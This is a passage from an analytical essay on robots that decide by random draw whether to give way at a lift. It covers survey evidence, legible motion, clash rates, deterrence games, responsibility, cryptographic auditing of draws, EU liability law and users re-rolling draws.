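This is a problem for the survey in the lift example. Its respondents could only say that the robot should give way or go first, so the 52% and the 48% may both include people who would rather have a random draw. A lopsided result could be misleading too, because if 80% say that the robot should give way, some of them may have only a slight preference and be happy for it to go first now and then. The operator could find out how many people would choose a draw by adding a third answer that describes it.

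### Why support ranges from 3% to 67%

The table shows how often people chose a random draw and which alternatives they had.

| Study and case | Alternatives to the draw | Answers choosing the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Robohub, two motorcyclists | Only brake, don't detect helmets, or hit a particular rider | 3% |
| Keren and Teigen, crash victims | Save one or the other | 17% |
| Keren and Teigen, kidney | Choose one patient or the other | 26% |
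| McElfresh and colleagues, kidney | Choose one patient or the other | 30% |
| Bodenschatz and colleagues, car | Kill one pedestrian or two | 31% |
| Bodenschatz and colleagues, real money | Cancel one person's pay or two people's | 46% |
| Bodenschatz and colleagues, hospital | Save one patient or the other | 51% |
| Keren and Teigen, evening out | Play or concert | 52% |
| Paulo and colleagues, car | Kill a person of one kind or the other | 67% |

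Support for draws was lowest when people had another way to ignore personal traits, and highest when the only alternative was to pick a victim by sex, status or age. The most puzzling difference is that 51% supported a draw in Bodenschatz and colleagues' hospital case, but only 26% did in Keren and Teigen's kidney case. Bodenschatz and colleagues adapted their case from the kidney study, and the patients' ages and chances of success are almost the same. In the kidney study, Dutch students could choose a coin toss to decide between patients. In the hospital study, American adults decided whether software should use a "random draw". People may find it more acceptable for a machine to draw lots than for a doctor to toss a coin, but the wording or the sample could also explain the difference.

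### Testing a draw at the lift

An operator can learn little from these studies about how residents would react to living with a draw. Most of them describe a single dilemma with very high stakes, and even the milder ones don't repeat the same conflict between the same people. Any odds they state are equal and don't come from a survey. The participants also decide for others or imagine doing so. In the money game, 150 people could lose their pay, but Bodenschatz and colleagues report only what the deciders chose. They also mention anecdotal evidence from Pennsylvania hospitals that allocated remdesivir, a Covid-19 drug, by lottery, where patients who missed out still supported the system. The lift studies by Babel and Kim and their colleagues involved a more realistic conflict, but neither compared a draw with a fixed rule.

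A field experiment could test all of this in apartment buildings that already have a delivery robot. Researchers would randomly assign each building one of four policies: the robot always gives way, always goes first, alternates between the two, or chooses at random each time. Residents would get an equally detailed explanation of their building's policy. For two months, they would rate the robot's behaviour on their phones after each encounter, and users would rate each delivery.

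The most useful comparison would be between residents who have just lost a draw and residents who have just lost to a robot that always goes first. After a first encounter, both groups have waited once, for the same length of time. If those who lost the draw are less annoyed, the procedure must have made the difference. If the gap appears only after several encounters, it more likely comes from the rides that residents in the draw group have won in the meantime. The buildings with alternation would then show whether people care about having a chance or simply about getting their share.

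An experiment testing odds set by a survey would need some buildings where opinion is lopsided, because residents couldn't tell a 52% chance from a coin toss. If 70% of residents in each of several buildings want the robot to give way, researchers could have it give way with 70% probability in all of them, but tell residents in only half the buildings that the number came from their survey answers. Researchers should also count complaints and how often residents take the stairs, because residents who are fed up with the robot may stop rating it.

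The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference between two policies. They would need about 140 residents for each policy if everyone's ratings were independent. But neighbours share a robot and a lift, so their ratings will be correlated. With 20 residents per building and a correlation of 0.05, the number needed rises by a factor of

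1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

to about 275 residents, or 14 buildings for each policy. Comparing only the residents who have just lost would take more.

A laboratory version would cost much less. Pairs of participants could compete 20 times for a place in a simulated lift, with the loser of each round waiting 30 real seconds. This would show how people react to a run of losses, although they would know that the experiment would end within the hour.

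## What bystanders lose when they cannot predict the robot

Even a resident who accepts the draw has to decide whether to walk in when the lift doors open. The odds are of little use to her then, because she needs to know what this robot is about to do before she steps forward. Otherwise she and the robot may both start forward and stop short of each other, or both hang back until the doors close.

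A robot that decides by random draw can still show a resident what it will do. Nobody can predict the result before the draw, but it is fixed afterwards. The robot could draw while travelling along the corridor, before its sensors detect anyone, and apply the result if it then meets someone at the lift. Its behaviour is then as settled as it would be under a fixed rule. The remaining uncertainty is whether the resident can tell what the robot will do from its movement, a light or a spoken sentence.

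### Legible movement

Roboticists call movement legible if it lets an observer infer the robot's goal quickly and confidently. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished this from predictable movement, which matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. The two can conflict. If a robot's hand reaches straight for one of two objects close together, its path is predictable, but for a while observers can't tell which object it will pick up. If the hand first swings away from the other object, they can tell sooner, but the path is less predictable.

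Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, model the observer's inference with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | movement) ∝ P(movement | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is what the observer believed before the robot moved, and it depends on the operator's policy. A resident who knows that the robots follow a fixed rule is nearly certain from the start and hardly has to look. If the robot instead decides at random, with a 52% chance of giving way, she starts from almost even odds and has to rely on the signal. Suppose the robot slows near the door, and that a robot about to give way is nine times as likely to do this as one about to go first. She can then be 91% sure that it will give way. If she already knew that these robots give way 95% of the time, the same slowing would make her more than 99% sure.

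Dragan and Srinivasa tested their model online with 432 recruits. Some of them watched a video of a dot, a two-armed robot or a person moving towards one of two objects, and stopped the video when they thought they knew which one. On a score that rewarded early correct answers, viewers averaged 6.75 for the exaggerated movement and 5.73 for the direct one, a statistically significant but small difference. Random guessing would have scored 2.5.

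Exaggerated motion makes a robot's goal clearer only up to a point. In a further experiment, when the path strayed very far from the expected one, viewers were more inclined to believe that the robot was heading for neither object. A delivery robot that gives way at a lift by reversing halfway down the corridor might similarly look as if it no longer needed the lift. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) gives abrupt replanning and jitter as examples of motion that violates expectations even when the goal is legible. Once a robot has shown the result of its draw, it should therefore keep to it unless safety requires it to stop.

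### A random choice shown early

One experiment comes close to testing a decision that is made at random and then signalled by the robot. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026), 45 people walked back and forth along a hallway two metres wide while a robot came towards them. In one condition, the researchers assigned the robot a passing side at random, and it steered towards that side from the start. In another, it only avoided collisions and signalled nothing.

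The researchers measured how long before their closest approach the person and the robot were already on course to pass at least 0.8 metres apart. This averaged 1.22 seconds when the robot chose a side at random and showed its choice, and 0.28 seconds when it gave no signal. At the speeds in the experiment, they settled who would go where at a distance of nearly two metres with the signal and less than half a metre without it. People seem to have a habit of passing on one side, and without a signal 76% of encounters ended that way. The robot that signalled its random choice followed this habit only about half the time and still coordinated better with people.

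This is good evidence that a random choice need not cause confusion if the robot shows it in time. But the researchers added the timing analysis after seeing their other results, and participants did not report that they could tell significantly better where the robot was heading. They also rated the random and silent robots equally competent, at 5.05 out of 9, while two versions that adapted to the person's movement scored 5.66 and 5.75. One participant complained that the random robot "didn't adapt to my walking style".

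A robot that draws lots at the lift can't adapt in this way without abandoning the odds set for the draw. In the hallway, left and right were equally good for both parties, so the robot lost nothing by taking whichever side the person left free. At the lift, someone has to wait, and if the robot ignored the result of its draw whenever a resident seemed keen to go in, the rides would go to whoever walked fastest towards the door.

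### Clashes at the lift door

In the lift example, suppose the resident knows the odds and always steps forward, because the robot gives way in 52% of encounters. In the other 48%, the robot goes too, which makes 4,800 clashes a day across the fleet. Hanging back would be no better, because the robot would also be waiting in 52% of encounters. If everybody knows and follows a fixed rule, there are almost no clashes, whichever action the rule prescribes.

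Without a signal, a bystander can do no better than guess the likelier action. If the robot gives way with probability p, the guess is wrong in a share of encounters equal to the smaller of p and 1 − p. With an 80 to 20 split it is wrong 20% of the time, and with an even split it is wrong half the time. This is a problem for supporters of randomising, because their case is strongest near an even split, when the robot is also hardest to predict.

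With an early signal, the resident steps into the robot's way only if the robot is going first and she doesn't notice the signal in time. If m is the probability that she doesn't notice it in time, the clash rate is 0.48 × m.

*Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) provides some figures for m. In an online study, 210 people watched short videos of a four-legged robot, for instance at a crosswalk or passing a pedestrian, and predicted what it would do next. With no signal, about 14% of answers were right. Body language, such as leaning or crouching, raised this to 44%, lights to 58%, speech to 82% and written text to 88%. The table applies these rates to the lift, treating every wrong answer as a missed signal.

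| Policy at the lift | Clashes in 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule that everyone knows | About 0 |
| Draw, no signal | 4,800 |
| Draw, shown by body language | About 2,700 |
| Draw, shown by lights | About 2,000 |
| Draw, announced by speech | About 860 |
| Draw, shown as text | About 580 |

These numbers are only illustrative. The real number of clashes could be lower, since someone who misreads a robot might wait. But the viewers had nothing to do except watch, and Cohen and colleagues warn that videos may overestimate how well text and speech work in person. Viewers also answered after the clip had ended, so the study didn't test whether they would have understood in time to stop walking. Even with the best signal in the table, a random draw produces hundreds of clashes a day that a well-known rule would avoid. Each clash causes brief embarrassment and a delay of a few seconds,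 provided the robot brakes.

### Strangers, children and blind people

Regular users can make up for a poor signal with experience. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes a street in Rome where residents, who know how Roman drivers behave, cross calmly through the traffic while tourists hesitate and then dash. People can learn a robot fleet's behaviour much faster if every robot follows the same rule. Someone who knows that the robots all act alike can learn how they act from one encounter. What she learns in her own building also holds in a hospital across town, and a hotel can tell guests what to expect with a notice beside the lift that says "The robot will let you go first."

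If the robot makes a fresh draw at each encounter, a resident who has met it every day for ten years will still guess its next decision correctly only 52% of the time. She would need about 2,500 encounters, or nearly seven years of daily encounters, to distinguish a 52% chance from an even one with reasonable confidence. She could learn the odds immediately from a notice, but she still wouldn't know whether to step forward.

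The other ways of dividing the encounters are easier to learn. Under fixed assignment, a resident soon knows how the robot in her building behaves, although she may be wrong about the next building's. Alternation is predictable for anyone who knows what happened last time. Most people won't know, because the last encounter was probably with somebody else, but a display on the robot could show whose turn it is as soon as the previous ride ends. That gives people far more warning than a signal in the last few seconds. An operator can therefore achieve proportional outcomes with much less uncertainty than a fresh draw creates.

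People with no experience of the robot, such as a hotel guest or a patient's visitor, depend most on the signal, but it works less well for some of them. A blind visitor can't see a light, a line of text or a lean to one side. She could hear speech, but Cohen and colleagues point out that noise and language differences limit it, so a tourist may not understand it. A small child may not be able to read the text, or understand why the robot that let her in yesterday is going ahead of her today.

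Averages can hide this problem. Cohen and colleagues found that adding a second signal to text or speech didn't make viewers more accurate, but text alone would still exclude people who can't see the screen and have only speech to rely on. An operator who randomises the decision should test the robot separately with blind people, children and visitors rather than rely on a good average.

People who are merely distracted may cope better. Goyal and colleagues repeated their hallway test with 45 new participants, who listened to a recording and answered questions on a phone as they walked. The two adaptive robots, whose movements showed which side they would take, still settled the encounter 1.78 and 2.35 seconds before the closest approach, compared with 0.81 seconds for the silent robot. The researchers did not include the random robot in this test. Both groups of participants also had a narrow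 range of ages, averaging 22 and 24.

### Robots that always give way

Predictability has its own drawback if the robot always yields. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) explains this by comparing a pedestrian and a car at a crosswalk to players in the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The pedestrian would like to cross without waiting but has far more to lose from a collision. A human driver might be drunk or looking at a phone, so pedestrians usually let the car pass even when they have the right of way.

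A self-driving car removes that chance. UC Santa Cruz's *driving change* recounts that the pedestrian in Millard-Ball's model yields to a conventional car but crosses in front of a self-driving one, which yields. As long as the car has room to brake, people can walk out whenever they like. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes him as writing that, for the passenger, it would be "like driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". He doesn't see this only as a problem, because cities could accept slower cars and give the streets to people on foot instead of fencing pedestrians in to keep the traffic moving.

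The prediction depends on pedestrians knowing which cars will stop. In The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*, Millard-Ball notes that while human-driven and self-driving cars share the roads, people may not be able to tell them apart and may wait as a precaution. Delivery robots don't create this uncertainty because nobody mistakes them for human couriers.

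At a busy lift, a robot that always gives way could wait a long time. If a resident wants nine out of every ten rides in the morning rush and the robot yields each time, it will miss nine rides on average before it gets one. If it instead goes first in 48% of these encounters, and residents respect that, it will miss fewer than one ride on average. In a quiet building where only one ride in ten is contested, a robot that always yields will rarely miss a ride, so the operator gains little by having it refuse to yield.

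In the extreme case, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem, a cautious robot in a crowd stops making progress. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, think the problem is most serious where nobody has clear legal priority, including the pavements and corridors that delivery robots use. They cite a questionnaire, a video analysis and Millard-Ball's model as evidence that pedestrians may take advantage of vehicles that always stop, though only the video analysis looked at what people did.

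There is even less evidence from working fleets. Researchers have watched service robots in public places, and *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) mentions one team that put robotic rubbish bins in plazas in Manhattan and Brooklyn. But observing how people respond to a robot can't show whether they would push in less if it sometimes didn't yield. Yunji reports that its active robots average 74 tasks a day, which suggests that people in hotels and hospitals don't constantly block them and that indoor delivery robots don't normally freeze. The figure doesn't show how many rides the robots lost.

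### Refusing to yield some of the time

Game theorists have proposed a remedy that resembles a random draw. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara, Markkula and colleagues, 2018) models a vehicle and a pedestrian approaching the same point in a series of turns. On each turn, both choose simultaneously whether to go fast or slow. Going slow loses time, but a crash is much worse for both. If the vehicle were certain to slow down eventually, the pedestrian would never need to, so the vehicle has to keep some chance of not yielding. When the two can signal only through their positions, their best strategies therefore include a small chance that neither yields and they collide. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) uses simulated games to study whether pedestrians could dominate cautious cars, and suggests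 that cities may need new traffic rules.

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, put the model into a real one-passenger vehicle. Twenty-seven people each crossed its path 20 times. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to take small steps so that they were slow too. The pedestrian went first in 57% of the recorded conflicts and the vehicle in 43%. As the model predicts, people were more likely to have yielded the closer they came.

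The participants seemed surprisingly unafraid of a crash. Their behaviour fitted the model best if they treated one as no worse than losing three seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that people may have been avoiding an uncomfortably close approach as well as a collision. A person on board could cut the power and had to do so three times. The participants involved said afterwards that they had been testing this person on purpose and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. Everyone faced the same kind of controller, so the experiment doesn't show whether a vehicle that always yielded would have fared worse.

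A simplified, single-turn version of the game shows what this means for the lift. Let T be what the resident loses by waiting for the next ride and C what she loses if she and the robot both go. If the robot goes with probability q, stepping forward costs her qC on average, so she has a selfish reason to hold back only when

q > T/C

With a 30-second wait and a clash that feels no worse than a three-second wait, T/C is 10, so no probability of the robot going first would deter her. A robot that goes first 48% of the time will deter her only if she minds a clash more than about a minute's wait. She probably won't, since the robot has to brake for her, and if its braking also leaves her with the lift, she can get the lift every time by walking in, whatever the draw. A signal doesn't help here, because she already understands it. At the lift, then, a safe draw works only among people willing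 to respect the result.

The randomness also has a different purpose. In the game, the vehicle sometimes refuses to yield so that people will be wary of it, and the right probability depends on how bad it is to wait or to crash. The operator in the lift example takes its odds from a survey and would be happy for everyone to know the result in advance. Evidence that occasional refusal discourages pushing in would not show that 48% is the right rate, or that people who get out of the way consider it fair.

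### When a clash could hurt someone

The threat would be more effective if a clash were worse for the resident, but an operator should not make it worse. Soni and Fox acknowledge that the law did not allow their vehicle to hit anyone, and they had a human ready to cut the power. A robot that is heavy or fast enough to injure people must brake whatever number it has drawn because, as stated at the start, both actions have to be safe before they go into a draw.

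Deterrence also fails the people most at risk. It works on someone who sees the robot, knows that it may not stop and decides to wait. A toddler running for the lift doesn't weigh that risk, and a blind man may not know that a robot is in front of him. They would be hit because of a threat meant for bolder people. If the robots' refusal to yield injured someone in one encounter in 100,000, a fleet with 10,000 encounters a day would injure someone every ten days on average.

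Fox and colleagues suggest other forms of signalling to reduce the chance of a collision in their model, and Soni and Fox discuss replacing the threat of a crash with the discomfort of a close approach. Using discomfort is safer, but the burden would still fall on timid people, because those who don't mind a robot coming close would keep pushing in front of it.

A robot can be predictable without always giving way, so an operator can protect deliveries without any threat. The robot could board in order of arrival. If it and a resident arrive together, it could let two lifts go and take the third. A countdown display would let even a first-time visitor know what to expect. In the busy lobby described above, the robot would miss at most two rides as long as people kept to the rule. If someone stepped in anyway, the robot would stop and the dinner would be a few minutes late.

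## Who answers for a random decision, and how a draw can be checked

A resident who had to wait for the next lift may ask the building's manager why the robot went first. The manager can say that the random draw favoured the robot, but the resident may also want to know who decided to use random numbers, who chose 52%, whether the draw was rigged, and whether the robot should have drawn lots in her case. Each question needs different evidence, and one person can't always answer all four.

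| Question | Who answers in the lift example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who allowed a draw for this choice? | The company, and the manager who accepted the policy for the building | A dated policy |
| Who set the odds? | The company, which took them from a survey | The survey and the settings in each software version |
| Was the draw honest? | The company | A record that outsiders can recompute |
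| Did this encounter belong in the draw? | The company, which wrote the conditions for using it | What the robot had detected before it drew |

A good answer to one question doesn't settle the others. A draw may be run honestly in an encounter that should never have been decided by one, for instance because the resident was ill.

### Responsibility for the odds

The company bears some responsibility for the resident's wait, because it chose to give her a 48% chance of waiting. It also knew that its robots would make about 4,800 people wait each day, and left only their identities to chance. Since nobody singled her out, she can't accuse the company of preferring her neighbour.

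The argument also has implausible results when the odds change. If the robots always go first, the company is plainly responsible for every wait. It would be strange if that responsibility vanished once the robots gave way in one encounter out of 100, and there is no obvious point at which it would vanish as their chance of going first fell from 99% to 48%. A draw therefore leaves responsibility with whoever set the odds. If a city required odds of 52% by law, the city would answer for the number and the company for running the draw properly. The survey respondents only said what a robot should do, and had no say in whether the company turned their answers into odds.

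Some philosophers worry about "responsibility gaps", which may arise when automated systems make decisions that nobody can fully control or predict. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* describes how two companies responded to crashes in 2016. Google accepted partial responsibility when its self-driving car hit a bus, while Tesla, after a fatal crash on "autopilot", stressed that its customers had to assume "control and responsibility". A draw creates no such gap because, although nobody can predict a single result, the company knows the odds exactly and can change them with an update.

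There is little evidence on how people assign blame for a random result. Bodenschatz and colleagues collected moral ratings of the choice to draw lots, not of blame for the result. De Freitas and Cikara came closer to measuring blame when they found that cars killing at random cause less outrage, but they compared random killing with deliberate targeting. A better test for the lift would describe the same injury to two groups, telling one that the robot always goes first and the other that it had drawn lots. Both groups would then divide the blame among the user, the manager and the company.

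### Bad luck and shared costs

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, ask whether users of self-driving cars should answer for crashes. They would accept a duty to watch the road and intervene only if users can prevent accidents that way. They cite German figures of about one accident per 1.46 million kilometres and doubt that an idle passenger could stay alert for such a rare event. They argue that if users had no real chance to intervene, publicly blaming them for a death would be a form of defamation.

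Another option is to hold users responsible because they chose to use a car, knowing that it might hurt someone. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reject holding only the user whose car crashes responsible, because that user took the same risk as all the others and was just unlucky. The philosopher Thomas Nagel thinks luck can matter morally, but only when someone has already done something wrong. On his view, a careless driver who kills a child deserves far more blame than an equally careless driver who meets nobody, while a faultless driver deserves none. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that no driver is entirely faultless, since driving always puts others at risk. On Nagel's view, luck would then make an enormous difference to the blame for even the slightest fault, which they find absurd.

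They prefer to make all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps based partly on distance travelled. The same idea works for delivery robots. If a robot draws "go first" and runs over a resident's foot, the user upstairs has done the same as every other customer. A small charge on every delivery could pay for such injuries without anyone having to blame the user for an unlucky draw. This avoids some of the difficulty that Thoma sees in sharing responsibility between users and designers, at least for compensation.

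Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin want to limit carmakers' liability because safer cars would save lives and heavy liability might stop companies from developing them. That reason is much weaker for a robot at a lift bringing someone dinner, which offers no comparable benefit. Even for cars, they would not excuse a manufacturer that knowingly sold a dangerous design because fixing it cost too much.

They also argue that whether a decision is in someone's interest depends on the chances at the time, not on how it turned out. If a friend advises a traveller to fly because flying is safer than going by boat, the advice was good even if the plane crashes. In the same way, one lost draw doesn't show that the policy was bad for the resident. But this holds only if the policy doesn't raise the risk for an identifiable group. Compared with robots that always give way, a draw raises the chance of waiting from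 zero to 48% for residents who never order deliveries, so the company can tell them that the draw is fair but not that it is in their interest.

### Why the code is not enough

Bodenschatz and colleagues see an advantage in letting machines draw lots, because the people affected or an impartial third party can check the draw by reviewing the program code. A person who tossed a coin over a matter of public interest would need something like a notary to show that the toss was fair.

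*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) shows that reviewing the code is not enough to check a random decision. A reviewer can see that the software requests a random number, but not which number it received in a particular case. Any result the draw could have produced looks valid, so even if a coin lands heads 99% of the time, nobody can show that a single decision based on tails was improper. The operator could also rerun the program until it gave the result they wanted. This is easier with a computer, which can try millions of draws in minutes, than with a machine that tumbles numbered balls and produces only a few results an hour.

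Kroll and colleagues argue that a random result can be a source of fairness only if the operator can neither control nor predict it. The result must also bind the operator. Grinbaum holds that apparent randomness is enough, which would make checks unnecessary as long as people trusted the robot. But residents who suspect that the company favours its customers need more than the company's assurance that the draw was random.

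### How to check a draw

A cryptographic commitment is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The company runs its secret number through a procedure that produces a commitment, which it publishes, and an opening key, which it keeps. Outsiders can't work out the secret number from the commitment. When the company later reveals the number and the key, anyone can check that they match the commitment. The company can't substitute another number, because finding one that also matched would take an impractical amount of computing.

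Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) uses a commitment to select airport passengers for searches. At the lift, the same method would have five steps:

1. Before the day's first delivery, the company picks a secret number, R, and publishes a commitment to it in a place with a reliable date, such as a newspaper.
2. Someone then rolls dice in public to produce a second number, S. The key for the day is K = R + S.
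3. When a robot meets a resident, it writes an event record with the building, the lift, the date and the number of the encounter. A published formula turns K and this record into a whole number from 1 to 100. The robot gives way if the number is 52 or lower.
4. The robot acts on the result and gives the resident a copy of the record.
5. At the end of the day, the company reveals R and the opening key. Anyone can check R against the commitment, add S and recompute the result.

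This is a keyed draw, meaning it is computed from a secret number and facts about the encounter, so the same inputs always give the same result. Suppose R is 6,180 and the dice give 352, so K is 6,532. For "Building 12, lift A, 3 March, encounter 7", the formula returns 61 and the robot goes first. That evening, the resident can enter the same values and should also get 61. A real secret would be much longer, because someone could try all 10,000 four-digit possibilities during the day and see which fitted the results so far.

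Rolling dice stops the company from testing thousands of secret numbers in advance and choosing one that favours its customers, but only if the company commits to R before anyone rolls them. Kroll and colleagues also discuss a public "beacon", run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that publishes new random data every few minutes. Some people distrust it because the institute let the National Security Agency weaken earlier standards for random numbers. Combining numbers from several parties is safer, because the total is unpredictable as long as at least one of them chose at random. A tenants' association could supply one of the numbers.

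Publishing every event record would reveal when people come and go. The company could instead give each resident only her own record and publish commitments to the rest. It could then use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Kroll and colleagues describe a proof that a committed rule, applied to committed inputs, gives the committed result.

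Privacy matters even more if the robot always gives way to some people, such as residents who are ill, and draws lots with everyone else. Princeton CITP's *Accountable Algorithms* discusses a similar problem in airport security, where staff search everyone on a secret list and a random 5% of other passengers. Cryptography can let a passenger confirm that the decision was correct without learning whether it came from the list or from chance. In the same way, a resident could check that the robot had treated her correctly without learning which of her neighbours were ill.

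### What recomputing cannot show

The method proves that a result follows from the key and the event record, but not that the record is true. As Kroll and colleagues point out, logs are ordinary computer files that someone can rewrite. The company could leave out an encounter or falsely record that nobody was at the lift.

The robot's software could also choose between records. It needs K during the day, so it could compute the result for encounter 7 and, if the robot should give way, label the meeting encounter 8 instead. With two labels to choose from, the robot could go first in 73% of encounters instead of 48%, and every result would still pass the check. To make this harder, the robot could send each record immediately to a computer that the company doesn't control. Residents' copies would reveal later changes and missing numbers. But only a witness or a camera could expose a robot that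 recorded a false description from the start, or that computed the right result and then did something else.

The company might also refuse to open its commitment, or claim to have lost the opening key. Everyone would then know that it had broken the procedure, but not what it was hiding. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could punish the company and assume the worst about the missing information.

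Recomputing a result also can't show whether the odds were reasonable or whether the encounter belonged in the draw. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies to Kroll and colleagues that technical tools can't guarantee the absence of bias, because its causes often lie in wider social processes rather than in the code. Suppose poorer tenants live in buildings with a single slow lift. A properly run draw with the same odds everywhere would still delay them more than people in buildings with several fast lifts. Only comparing actual waiting times would reveal this.

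### Finding bias in a log

A resident can't infer bias from one lost ride, since the robot is supposed to go first 48% of the time. Even five losses in a row are weak evidence, because an unbiased draw gives some residents that result.

A log of many encounters is more informative. Suppose the robots should give way 52% of the time but really do so 55% of the time. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting this, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if the odds are correct. With p₀ as the promised share and p₁ as the real one, the number of encounters needed is approximately

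[1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. The result is about 2,200 encounters. A fleet with 10,000 encounters a day reaches that number in just over five hours, but a building with one a day would take six years. So residents need access to data from the whole fleet to detect a small bias, because their own building's log is too short.

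A fleet total can also hide favouritism. Suppose the robots secretly give way only 45% of the time when carrying orders from premium customers, who account for a tenth of encounters. The fleet's overall share falls to 51.3%, which is hard to distinguish from 52% in one day's data. If premium orders are checked separately, about 400 encounters are enough to detect the difference, and the fleet has 1,000 a day. The log must therefore record each customer's type.

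Auditors who compare many groups will also find differences that arise by chance. Even if the draw is honest, 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Auditors can lower the false-alarm risk for each comparison to 0.25%, but they would then need about 4,100 encounters per group to detect a shift from 52% to 55%.

Recomputing a draw can expose a single wrong result, but it won't reveal that the robots are choosing between event records, because each result is still correct. Statistics can reveal this, because the share of "go first" results rises. They can also uncover honest mistakes. Kroll and colleagues cite the 1969 US lottery that selected men for military service by birthday. Nobody had tampered with it, but later analysis showed that it was biased by month of birth.

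### Liability and logging law in December 2026

A resident who only has to wait a minute has no claim under the EU's new product liability rules. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date from 9 December. Without that change, neither the new rules nor the old ones would have covered a robot supplied on 9 December, because the old rules cover only products supplied before that day.

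Under the directive, software is a product. An injured resident has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects in software updates under its control, so it can't avoid liability for a faulty draw by showing that the robot was safe when it left the factory.

The log could be important evidence. If the resident presents a plausible claim, the court can require the company to disclose relevant evidence in its possession. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the robot was defective, though the company may rebut this. A company that never kept a log has no log to disclose, but the court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the resident shows that a defect is likely.

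Articles 12 and 19 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, require logs for high-risk systems, and Article 86 provides a right to an explanation of certain decisions. None of these duties applies to an ordinary delivery robot's draw in December 2026. In 2026 the EU postponed the main high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

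The same amendment moved machinery, which normally includes delivery robots, to a list of products exempt from most of the Act. Articles 12, 19 and 86 don't apply directly to products on that list. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* likewise concludes that the Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI no longer apply to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent health and safety requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the logging duties, but the amendment doesn't require them to include the right to an explanation.

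Even then, the new requirements may not cover the draw. They concern high-risk AI that is a safety component or is itself a machine. Under the amendment, software used only for convenience or service efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The robot's collision avoidance would probably count as a safety component, but the software that decides who boards first might not.

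Under Rule 37(e)(2)(A) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a federal court may presume that lost electronic information was unfavourable to a party if that party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, intending to deprive the other side of it. The EU presumption doesn't require intent, only a failure to disclose. Neither rule requires a company to log every draw.

### When the robot could have waited

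The directive doesn't mention random decisions, so a court would have to apply the directive's general test of whether the robot provided the safety that people are entitled to expect. Suppose a robot draws "go first" and, while entering the lift, knocks away a resident's walking stick, and she breaks her wrist. The robot could have waited for the next ride without harming anyone.

The fairness of the draw has no bearing on whether the robot was safe, though the company might offer it as a defence. If entering the lift that way was dangerous, the design is defective whether the robot does it every time or only 48% of the time. The company would also struggle to argue that the robot had to go first, because it had included waiting in the draw as an acceptable option. A company whose robots always went first could try to argue that deliveries needed priority.

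Under the directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better one is on the market, so the resident couldn't prove a defect just by pointing to a rival robot that always gives way. She could reply that her complaint is about something this robot could already do.

The draw matters more if the robot enters safely but the resident collapses while waiting for the next lift. A court would probably ask what the robot had detected and what its designers should have foreseen. If she had told the robot she felt ill, she could argue that the software was defective because it still drew lots. If nothing suggested she was ill, the company could reply that waiting for a lift is ordinary and that another passenger might have taken the same ride. She would also have to prove that the delay caused her injury.

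Courts may be less forgiving of designers than of people who have to act at once. According to *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice*, human drivers in a sudden emergency often react by reflex, so they are unlikely to be prosecuted unless their negligence caused the situation. The designers of a draw, by contrast, have months to decide what the robot should do when someone at the lift looks unwell.

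## How users can repeat or steer the draw

An honest draw can still produce the wrong shares if people can re-roll, meaning that they repeat or restart a request to get a new draw. In the lift example, suppose the robot draws as it sets off, so that it can signal the result in good time, and the app shows the result to the user upstairs. A user who sees that the robot will give way can cancel the order and place it again to get a new number.

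### Ordering again until the robot goes first

Each attempt has a 48% chance of producing a robot that goes first. If the draws are independent, the chance of getting at least one such result within k attempts is

1 − 0.52ᵏ

This comes to 73% for two attempts, 86% for three and 96% for five. If 20% of users try up to three times and the rest accept their first result, the robots go first in

(0.8 × 48%) + (0.2 × 86%) ≈ 56%

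of encounters. The minority view now prevails, although nobody has changed their mind, and about 760 more residents wait each day. A majority as narrow as 52% can disappear with far fewer re-rollers. If just over 5% of users tried up to three times, the robots would go first half the time.

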